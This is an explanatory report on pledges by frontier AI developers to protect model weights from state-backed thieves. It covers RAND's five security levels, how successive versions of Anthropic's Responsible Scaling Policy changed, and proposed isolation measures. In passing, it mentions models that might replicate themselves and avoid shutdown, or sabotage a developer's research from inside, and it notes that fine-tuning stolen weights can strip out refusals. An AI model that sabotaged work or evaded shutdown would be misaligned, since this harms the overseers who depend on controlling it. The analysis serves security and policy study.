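# Pledges to protect frontier AI models from state attackers at future capability levels

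## Why stolen model weights matter and how a security pledge is put together

Several companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, have promised to protect those models from theft by governments. Each promise takes effect only once a model reaches a level of ability that the company has described in advance. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* summarises a Financial Times report of early December 2026 that the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, still lack defences strong enough to keep out sophisticated government-backed hackers.

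### What a thief gets

The pledges concern a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to store what the model learns. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimates that a leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Getting that much data out of a company is difficult, but Toner considers it possible.

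Training a frontier model costs far more than running it. RAND, the American research institute behind the most widely used study of weight security, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (RAND, 2024). It put the price of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, but RAND thinks a thief might work that out from the weights.

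Many of the safeguards on a commercial model are separate from its weights. When a customer sends a request to the developer's servers, other software can screen the question and the answer, log the exchange and flag an account that keeps asking about nerve agents. A thief who runs a stolen copy of the weights avoids that software. The model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is part of the weights, but further training on a fairly small set of examples can remove it. RAND concluded that for someone with the weights, "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". The developer also cannot recall a stolen model. By RAND's count in 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

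A government has larger uses for stolen weights than a criminal, who might sell them or run scams. Toner points out that the developers' own documents warn their systems might soon help with sophisticated cyberattacks, which intelligence agencies already carry out. Stolen models might also help governments break codes. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency warned on December 2 of a "significant threat" to encryption from undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies. A spy service that stole the model behind such a discovery could presumably use it to find the same weakness again and look for others. It could also retrain the model on its own intelligence files, for purposes the developer would never have agreed to.

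A government that stole a model could also use it to do AI research. Developers increasingly use their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work, and Toner describes a widespread view among researchers and chief executives that this could become a runaway loop in which AI builds better AI. How much the government would gain depends on its supply of chips, because the model needs hardware to run on and more for its experiments, and the United States restricts the export of some of the best chips.

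Developers act as though governments are already trying to steal their model weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch for risks among its own staff. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic says that people with false identities have sought jobs there and warns that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

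It is less clear what such efforts have yielded. The thefts that Toner lists involved other material: a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a Google employee copied confidential files about the company's AI chips, and hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of training data, in spring 2026. None of these is a known theft of frontier weights by a state. This is only weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew about had never become public.

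### Copying a model through its answers

Much of the talk in 2026 about China stealing American AI concerns distillation rather than stolen weights. In distillation, a company opens accounts with a developer, sends the developer's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Toner told the Senate that Anthropic had traced over 16 million such exchanges, made through more than 24,000 accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September three US security agencies named six companies and described billions of tokens extracted since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

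Distillation produces an imitation. According to Toner, a competitor cannot use it to steal a model wholesale, but can use it to speed up or skip some stages of building its own, chiefly making training data. Press coverage of an April 2026 White House memo seems to conflict on how good the imitations are. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports the memo's author, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, as saying that they appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. In the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he says that the copiers cannot replicate the models' full capabilities. Both could be true if the imitations are closest on the tasks that the copiers' questions covered. The Washington Examiner also wrote of foreigners "cracking into" American networks,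 a phrase that shows how easily distillation gets mixed up with the theft of weights, since distillation does not require breaking into a network.

Protecting the weights does very little to prevent distillation, because a distiller needs only the model's answers and can collect them even if the file sits on a guarded server that lets nothing else out. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes of attack, and some of its recommended measures address it, such as a cap on how many queries one set of credentials can make. But the main defence is to watch customers' accounts for abuse, which catches some honest customers too. A company could therefore keep a pledge about weights perfectly and still lose a good deal through its model's answers. Shutting out every distiller would not necessarily make the file hard to steal, either.

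### RAND's five levels

RAND sorted weight security into five levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to a class of attacker. It drew on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | What a system at this level should stop | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones who attack at random |
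| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top nations can run more than 100 times a year |
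| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

State attackers first become a major concern at SL4. The levels rank operations, and one agency can mount both SL4 and SL5 operations. An SL4 system should withstand a major intelligence service's routine operations. SL5 covers operations in which that service assigns a dedicated team to one target and tailors its research and methods to that organisation. RAND says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but it is more cautious about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system.

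Many pledges are little more specific than "security against state attackers", which could mean either SL4 or SL5. This ambiguity is a particular problem for deferred pledges, which take effect only when a model reaches a future capability level. A model that can speed up AI research or find flaws in encryption seems likely to become a priority target for governments. If a pledge takes effect at that point and delivers only SL4, the model will be protected against routine state operations at about the time it starts to attract higher-priority ones.

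Both definitions use the word "most", which leaves room for some attacks to succeed. If, for illustration, each routine operation against an SL4 system had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts would work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since defenders learn from the ones they catch. But one successful attempt is enough to steal the weights, and the developer cannot undo the theft.

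### The four parts of a pledge

A deferred pledge has four working parts, whatever names a company gives them: a trigger, an attacker, a standard and a consequence clause.

The trigger is the capability threshold that brings the pledge into force. Its effect depends on what the model must be able to do, who decides whether it can, and when they check. A thief can take weights as soon as training produces them, so a trigger that applies only at public release would leave a model exposed for as long as the company used it privately. Companies sometimes use unreleased models to automate their own research.

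The attacker is whoever the promised security should stop. Besides the choice between SL4 and SL5, it matters whether a pledge covers insiders. RAND deals with disgruntled employees at SL3, but its list of attack routes also includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates, all of which a state can use. If a pledge covers foreign hackers but not recruited employees, the same foreign government could still use those employees to steal the weights.

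The standard is the level of security the company promises. It can be an outcome (this attacker will probably fail) or a list of measures (these controls will be in place), and a company could meet one kind of standard without meeting the other. RAND lists measures for each of its security levels but calls the lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a company could implement every measure listed for SL4 and still be unable to stop the attackers SL4 is meant to stop. It also matters whether anyone outside the company checks that it meets the standard.

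The consequence clause states what the company must do if the model crosses the threshold before the security is ready. The company might have to stop training, lock the weights away, limit who can use the model, or only publish an explanation. This could plausibly happen, because RAND warned that some of the work for SL5 could take years, and a model could cross the threshold before that work is finished.

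Here is an invented pledge with all four parts:

> Once our models can substantially accelerate AI research, we will protect their weights against state-level attackers, with security in line with industry best practice. If these protections come late, we will take appropriate steps.

The pledge commits the company to almost nothing, although it sounds responsible. A binding version would set the trigger as a fixed score on a named test, which outsiders would run on every new model before anyone in the company used it. It would define the attacker as a top-priority operation by the most capable states, including recruited insiders. Once a model reached the trigger score, the company could neither use it nor train it further until an independent team found that the system met SL5. These terms might be so strict that no company would sign the pledge.

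Restoring any one of the original phrases would make the pledge ineffective, even if the other three parts stayed strict. With "substantially accelerate" restored, the company can keep concluding that its models accelerate research only somewhat, and never have to meet the strict standard. If the independent team tests against "state-level attackers", an SL4 system passes. "Industry best practice" would require only what competitors already do. Faisal reports that Anthropic said in August 2026 that no frontier developer could yet stop state attackers who use new chains of unknown software flaws, so a company could match the best in its industry and remain open to the theft it had promised to prevent. With "appropriate steps" restored, the company can miss its deadline, set up a working group and continue training.

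Some vagueness in these pledges is reasonable. A company writing in 2023 about the models of 2026 had to describe abilities that nobody had yet seen. Security teams also have to keep some details from attackers, which RAND accepts. These reasons partly excuse a vague trigger or a standard described in little detail. They do much less to excuse a vague consequence clause, because saying when a company would stop training doesn't help an attacker steal its weights.

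## 2023 to May 2025: Anthropic promises ASL-4 and describes what would trigger it

Anthropic's deferred pledge is the easiest to follow because the company has kept every main version of it online. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, where it promised defences against opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive unaided. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 later.

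### September 2023: ASL-4 as an early guess

At ASL-3, Anthropic promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not steal them "without significant expense". It did not say how much expense. A large intelligence service would probably pay a lot for a model it badly wanted, so this was a promise to slow states down. In a footnote, Anthropic excluded about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state from the promise about non-state attackers, and left protection against those groups and against states to higher levels.

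Anthropic had to have the security working before it trained an ASL-3 model, not just before it released one. It reasoned that a thief could remove a model's trained refusals for less than 1 per cent of the training cost, so what counted was the model's underlying ability at any stage of training.

Anthropic called its description of ASL-4 an early guess. A model might need that level if it became the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or if it could replicate itself and avoid shutdown in the real world. It might also need ASL-4 if its weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program".

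In the accompanying security sketch, Anthropic wrote that theft should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if the thieves had help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself. It suggested secure rooms like those used by intelligence agencies, software protection fit for top-secret material, and outside audits. It also warned that the work would probably need new security research and "multiple years of advance planning". No later version up to May 2025 described ASL-4 security in nearly as much detail. But Anthropic did not commit to the sketch, and expected its guesses about higher levels to bear little resemblance to the final version.

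Anthropic did commit to a schedule for defining the levels. It compared its position to building an aeroplane while flying it, and thought that definitions of every future level written in 2023 would almost certainly not last. So it promised to stay one level ahead by defining ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before it first trained an ASL-4 model, and so on.

In one passage Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 as a whole, but elsewhere it committed only to define the dangerous capabilities and the tests for them. On the narrower reading, it could keep its promise without writing an ASL-4 security standard.

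Anthropic backed these promises with a commitment to pause training. It would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It designed the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin before the danger point. If a model triggered a test before the security for the next level was ready, Anthropic would stop training. If the model was in fact close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security in place. If a model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and its leaders would consider deleting them.

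### October 2024: a list of attackers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards rather than a class of model. Separate capability thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed. Under one threshold, a model would need ASL-3 security if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

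A model would cross the other threshold, which concerned AI research, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security for such a model, but expected to need a standard that would stop state-level thieves, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". It put off the details until its models could handle a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours.

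Version 2.0 also listed, for the first time, which attackers ASL-3 security should stop:

| In scope for ASL-3 | Out of scope for ASL-3 |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with new attack chains or by compromising insiders |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build attack chains from zero-days |
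| Corporate espionage teams | Highly sophisticated insiders working for a state |
| Other employees | |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | |

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, and an attack chain joins several steps or flaws to reach a target. Anthropic's changelog describes the list as a clarification, but it also weakened the pledge. The 2023 standard was meant to impose significant expense on any state attacker, while the standard from October 2024 did not cover a state that singled Anthropic out. Many of the same controls would still have slowed such a state down, but Anthropic no longer had to show that they did.

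Anthropic left these attackers out on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This is sensible for weapons, because a government that can mount a tailored attack on an AI company already employs weapons scientists, who may learn little from a model that is useful to an undergraduate. The argument is much weaker for a government that wants the weights to speed up its own AI research, which is presumably why Anthropic expected to need a higher standard at the research threshold.

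Anthropic set no threshold for hacking ability. It put hacking on a watch list for further study, where the abilities it would watch for included "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains". ASL-3 security did not have to withstand this kind of attack, so a model could have become able to produce such attacks without automatically requiring Anthropic to protect the model's weights against them.

### March 2025: two thresholds for ASL-4

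Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the first to tie ASL-4 to particular abilities. Anthropic added a second, higher weapons threshold, split the existing AI research threshold in two, and reserved ASL-4 for the higher threshold in each area.

| Threshold | Ability | Security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use CBRN weapons | ASL-3 |
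| CBRN-4 | "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" | ASL-4, as Anthropic expected |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| AI R&D-5 | "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | At least ASL-4, perhaps higher |

An appendix defines both upper thresholds more exactly. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it lets a team with the skills of newly qualified biology PhDs come close to the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The threshold is hard to test because nobody can run a realistic trial, but it describes a recognisable situation.

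The AI R&D-5 threshold is two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 average rate, achieved in one year, which Anthropic put at about a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute behind the best models grew about 35-fold a year in that period, by multiplying yearly factors of 4.2 for extra computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. Two years at that rate gives 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The factor of 3 is an informal estimate. If Anthropic had used 2 instead, the yearly rate would have been about 24 and the threshold about 550.

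The definition also measures the pace of the whole field, through the world's most capable model. Anthropic could confirm that AI progress had sped up this much only afterward, when the model responsible would already have been in use for some time. The wording partly allows for this by counting projected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. But someone at Anthropic has to make the projection, and accepting it would immediately require the company to have security that it had not yet described.

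Anthropic wrote very little about the security itself. For AI R&D-5, it explained in a parenthesis that the ASL-4 standard "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". For CBRN-4, it planned to add more "in a future update". The pledge therefore had a fairly specific trigger but no security standard, and its description of the attacker could fit either SL4 or SL5 on RAND's scale. It no longer mentioned the secure rooms, audits and helpful employees from the 2023 sketch.

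In the same version, Anthropic dropped its promise to stay one level ahead in defining tests. It explained in the changelog that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so having to define the tests for the next level would add needless complexity. Instead, it promised to review its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved up to stronger safeguards. It also promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached it.

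The stated reason is fair but incomplete. Models may not become skilled at weapons design and AI research at the same time, so a single label for both is awkward. Anthropic had just kept much of its promise, too, by naming the ASL-4 thresholds before it first applied ASL-3. But the old promise also made the company think through the next level while there was still time to prepare, a benefit the changelog doesn't mention. Under the replacement, Anthropic could publish the ASL-4 standard the day before it began training a model that needed it, which would be far too late for measures that take years to build.

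### May 2025: ASL-3 begins, with a narrower scope

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on 14 May and changed one footnote. ASL-3 had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". After the change, it excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. The standard covered basic insiders but not sophisticated ones, so it left out the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

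Anthropic explained why each of the two thresholds called for ASL-3. At CBRN-3, it feared that large numbers of people would use a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's protections, was more likely to cause this than theft, and it judged that the few employees able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. At AI R&D-4, it worried mainly that an AI system might sabotage the company's work from inside, which would not require stealing anything.

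The argument about jailbreaks is persuasive about how likely each route is, but less so about how much harm each would do. A developer can patch a jailbreak once it learns of it. But even if only a few employees could post the weights online, any one of them who did would permanently give everyone use of the model without safeguards.

Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the use of ASL-3 as a precaution. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed CBRN-3, though it had not established that it had. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved unlike anything they had tried before. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4.

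The narrower footnote therefore appeared at most 17 days before the first model that had to meet the standard. The documents do not show whether Anthropic weakened the standard to one it could meet. It may have checked each line before certifying its compliance and only then discovered that it had promised more than it intended. Either way, Anthropic was able to rewrite the standard it had to meet, and did so just before the standard first applied.

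Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. Anyone who needed access to the weights had to use a physical key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission was temporary. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, which might help against state attackers too. By its count, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related areas, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range it had expected to need. It was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and bypasses of them.

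The report explicitly excludes "nation-state attackers" and the most advanced hacking groups from its scope. In its announcement, Anthropic described the controls as primarily a defence against sophisticated non-state attackers and promised to keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

### Whose employees are insiders?

The new footnote left open the question of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run Claude in their own data centres and whose staff work on or near the machines that hold the weights. In November 2025 a critic argued publicly that this arrangement put Anthropic in breach of its own policy, because ASL-3 security is supposed to stop corporate espionage teams. The critic argued that if a senior executive at one of the three companies approved a theft, that company's team would have virtually unlimited physical access to the machines. The critic thought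 it about 50 per cent likely that at least one of the three had a team capable of this, and about 6 per cent likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Another participant put the chance near zero, since the theft would be a serious crime and would permanently damage the company responsible.

A respondent from Anthropic, who stressed that the decision was up to others, read "insider" as anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies. On that reading, the May revision had already put the scenario out of scope. Partner staff who could physically access the machines but had no authorised access to the weights remained in scope, and the respondent had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them. The critic doubted that. The respondent also said that the danger from models at this level came mainly from individuals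 and small terrorist groups, and offered to push for clearer wording in the next version.

The critic had expected the excluded group to be 50 to 100 people, and first estimated that the broader reading raised this to between 2,000 and 3,000. After the clarification, the critic lowered the estimate to hundreds, or perhaps only tens.

The policy's wording favours the critic. The footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and a separate requirement has Anthropic document how its models meet the same criteria in "third-party environments". The activation report adds that partners must run equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders. However, Anthropic defined the two kinds of insider by their access to systems that process weights, and that definition also fits a cloud engineer.

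The answer makes little difference for state attackers at ASL-3, because that standard does not cover a state programme that targets Anthropic, whoever it recruits. It would matter much more at ASL-4, because a government that cannot recruit anyone at Anthropic can try to recruit someone at the cloud companies. A standard meant to stop states would therefore have to cover thousands of people whom Anthropic neither hires nor manages.

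### The case for waiting

Anthropic could have started to build ASL-4 in 2023 but promised it for later. Its policies argue for waiting on four premises: protection should match danger, early security is costly, more will be known later, and a pause will cover the gap if the security is not ready in time.

Anthropic uses the term "proportionality" for the idea that protection should match danger. This is reasonable in general, but a model can become more dangerous after Anthropic tests it. Whoever steals the weights can train them further, combine them with better tools and wait for new methods. Anthropic recognised this in 2024, when it said its tests would include headroom in case someone stole a model in the following months and improved it past a threshold. It added that such effects are very difficult to estimate.

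A thief also keeps the weights for as long as they are useful, while the headroom covers only months. A government could therefore obtain a model that Anthropic had correctly stored under ASL-3 and later make it part of something that would have needed ASL-4. This risk is limited because a stolen model goes out of date as better ones appear, and it may lose most of its value to a government within a year or two. The danger is greatest for models just below a threshold, which are also the models a company is most likely to hold while its stronger security is unfinished.

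The premise about cost is mostly true, but it only justifies delaying the use of ASL-4, not the preparation for it. Security against states burdens everyone who works under it. The extreme measure, an isolated network with no outside connection, would prevent a company from serving the public from those machines at all, so it makes sense not to work that way before one has to. But most of the burden comes from operating under the strict rules. Designing the system, ordering the hardware, vetting the staff and doing the research cost money, but they do not slow down every researcher every day. A company could do all of that early and turn the system on late, which would also avoid the added expense of rushing.

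Anthropic's own history supports the premise that waiting would bring useful knowledge. In 2023 it treated early signs of self-replication as a reason for ASL-3. A year later it concluded that self-replication at the level it had first considered did not call for ASL-3. It also found that testing every three months forced its teams to rush. A detailed ASL-4 standard written in 2023 would probably have contained similar mistakes.

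But experience with models mainly improves the thresholds. Many of the defenses needed against a spy agency were familiar long before language models, as the 2023 sketch shows, and the remaining research takes years regardless of what anyone learns about AI in the meantime. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk, says reaching RAND's SL5 might take five years of research and development. If so, work that began in September 2023 would finish in late 2028.

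The warning that Anthropic planned to give itself was far shorter. At the company's estimate of 35-fold growth a year, the 2023 policy's sixfold safety margin lasts about half a year (log 6 ÷ log 35). At the pace that defines AI R&D-5, it lasts about three months. If the security takes five years to build and the company starts work when a model triggers a warning test, the model that needs the security arrives four and a half years before it is ready. A two-year project would be 18 months late. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. Version 2.0 of the policy dropped the sixfold figure.

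That makes the policy depend almost entirely on the pause. If Anthropic stops when its security is late, the delay costs the company money, but the public is not harmed. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect, and in 2023 the company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Painter directs policy at METR, the non-profit that introduced the framework behind Anthropic's policy, and writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that such conditional policies are mainly useful for giving companies a roadmap that keeps security in step with the technology. Painter also sees a need for clear guidelines for emergencies.

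The company could plausibly pause for a few weeks while engineers finish a control. A pause of several years is hard to believe, because the company would lose its customers, its staff and its place at the frontier. That prospect would create a strong incentive to decide that the model had not quite reached the threshold, or that the standard required less than it seemed to, and under this policy the chief executive and one other officer decide both questions. The commitment to pause is therefore credible only if the company started preparing years before, so that any pause would be short.

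A pause in training also does not protect the model that triggered it, because a state can steal the existing weights while the company waits. The 2023 policy therefore required Anthropic to lock down the weights of any model that had crossed the threshold. A lockdown leaves fewer ways to reach the weights, but it still has to withstand the same state that the company is not yet ready to defend against.

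Together, the four premises make a decent case for waiting to operate under ASL-4 and for leaving its fine details open, but not for delaying the work of preparing for it. Anthropic seems to have agreed in 2023, since it published its sketch of ASL-4 so that preparations could begin "as early as possible".

### How high should ASL-4 be?

The policies never made clear whether ASL-4 should stop every state attack or only ordinary ones. Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, was more definite in *The Checklist* (2024), an essay he called his own opinionated take. He expected the first AI systems able to transform the economy to need a strong version of ASL-4 that could withstand all but the most sophisticated state attacks. He also thought ASL-4 was roughly the most that Anthropic could put in place without seriously disrupting its research and products. He thought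 stronger protection would have to wait for ASL-5 and broadly superhuman systems, by which time he expected governments to be heavily involved.

A safety researcher from outside the company objected that this leaves out the most likely attacks. Bowman's bar corresponds roughly to RAND's SL4, which covers a state's routine operations. But Bowman also predicted that the weights of such models would be among the most sought-after resources in the world. A government that wanted them that much would go beyond routine operations to steal them. The critic argued that a developer needs at least SL5 once its AI makes the people who improve AI more than five times as productive, and that this would probably happen well before ASL-5. Within about a year of that point, even SL5 might not be enough.

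The objection is right that the bar does not match the likely attackers. Bowman reasonably sees SL5 as a heavy burden, and the critic largely agreed, particularly if it had to be done in a hurry. But the difficulty of providing that protection does not make a top-priority attack less likely.

Almost seven months after the essay, Anthropic moved closer to the critic's position. Version 2.1 makes ASL-4 the minimum standard at AI R&D-5 and adds that the company may need a higher one. It doesn't indicate what the higher standard would be or how long it would take to build.

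### If the capability comes first

In versions 2.0 to 2.2, Anthropic promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needs stronger safeguards that are not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, may approve interim measures that give the same assurance as the full standard but are quicker or simpler. Anthropic's example for security is moving the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network. The two officers must share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on changes to the policy.

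If interim measures were not enough because the safeguards against misuse were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use and replace it with a weaker one. If the weights were not secure enough, it would delete them. It expected to take either step only rarely.

The last step is a pause, in which Anthropic would not train any model that matched or exceeded the capabilities of the one it could not yet protect. It would monitor models during training and stop if one reached that level. Training could continue once the weights met the security standard, even if the safeguards against misuse were unfinished.

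This is a serious clause for ASL-3, because it specifies who decides, provides a realistic stopgap and ends in a penalty that a company would badly want to avoid. But it applies only to ASL-3. Every step refers to the ASL-3 standard or ASL-3 safeguards, and none mentions a model that needs ASL-4. The 2023 policy did not have this gap, because its rules for a pause referred to "the next ASL", whichever that was. The later versions require a check that a model is well short of the thresholds for which ASL-3 security is inadequate, but they set out no steps for a model that fails the check.

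The clause would be hard to apply to ASL-4, although one could argue that it applies by analogy, and the policy's general promise not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards supports that reading. An interim measure must give the same assurance as the full standard, which nobody can check when the ASL-4 standard does not exist. The isolated network in Anthropic's example must itself meet the ASL-3 standard, so its ASL-4 counterpart would have to meet the ASL-4 standard. That leaves deletion and a pause, when the model would be the most valuable the company had ever made.

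By March 2025, Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. This condition appears in a footnote to version 2.1, which version 2.2 repeats. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add only a little to the total danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. In 2023, by contrast, the company had foreseen loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless pursuit of AI, and had written that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

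The footnote applies poorly to weight security. If a rival's unprotected model helps anyone make a weapon, a second such model may add little danger. But a government that steals two leading models learns from both, and if Anthropic's is better, the rival's carelessness does not make the theft of Anthropic's model any less harmful.

Version 2.2 stayed in force until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the whole policy and turned its pledge to protect models from state attackers into a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic had still not published the update that was to explain what ASL-4 security entailed.

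## 2024 to 2026: what it would take to stop a state

Anthropic left ASL-4 security undefined, so the fullest public account of such protection is RAND's 2024 study. Its lead author, Sella Nevo, puts the number of recommended measures at 167 in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The study marks seven of them as critical and feasible within about a year. Nevo would start by restricting access to the weights, which first requires moving every copy into one system that controls and records access. Not every company had done this by May 2025, when some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, according to *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works on RAND's highest security level.

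### How RAND chose its measures

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insider threats. They compiled their list of 38 ways to steal weights from these interviews and from published cases. They included an attack if someone had demonstrably used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for secret cases. The list includes old flaws in unpatched software, tapped cables, tampered equipment, blackmail, a military takeover of the building, and attacks specific to AI, such as working out a model's weights from its answers.

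The experts then scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed with it against an ordinary technology company. The researchers placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight attacks are probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

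This method is a better guide to the lower levels than to the upper ones, because the experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's lists for SL4 and SL5 are compromises between these views.

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
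| Where the weights are | Separate machines with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that run the model but cannot release it |
| Data allowed out | For example, 5 per cent of the weights' size a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
| Software | Only reviewed programs | In-house, or from an extremely reliable source |
| Access to the machines | No one person or pair can get in without further approval | Nobody works alone; armed guards |
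| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight |

In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was out of reach and said that carrying out all the SL5 measures would "likely require assistance from the national security community". It made neither claim about SL4, but several SL4 measures also relied on products that were immature or did not exist, and RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4.

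In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published a first draft standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It shows in more detail how the hardest measures would affect the people who work under them.

### Isolation and locked hardware

A hacker abroad cannot reach an isolated network directly, however many software flaws they know, but somebody can still carry an attack inside. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that people had plugged stray USB sticks into systems at several American nuclear sites. An attacker can also buy a $180 USB cable that looks ordinary but gives them wireless control of the computer it is plugged into.

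Working on such a network is much harder for researchers. Anyone who needs direct access to the weights has to work on site, and engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to diagnose a breakdown. Public products cannot run on one, so RAND proposed a sealed device for them, modelled on the ones that protect the internet's most sensitive encryption keys. It would hold the whole model and answer questions, but would have no function that outputs the weights. RAND knew of no working example in 2024. Two years later, such a device still had to be designed and built, and experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it eighth among the most important priorities.

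Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce the burden with an isolated network containing a stricter zone, which they call a weight enclave. Only tested and signed code may run in the enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Elsewhere in the isolated network, researchers and AI models can experiment more freely. Each enclave must fit in one building, and any large transfer between enclaves must go on encrypted drives. These limits might prevent training a model across several sites at once. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of multi-site training could still work if staff carried the updates between sites once a day.

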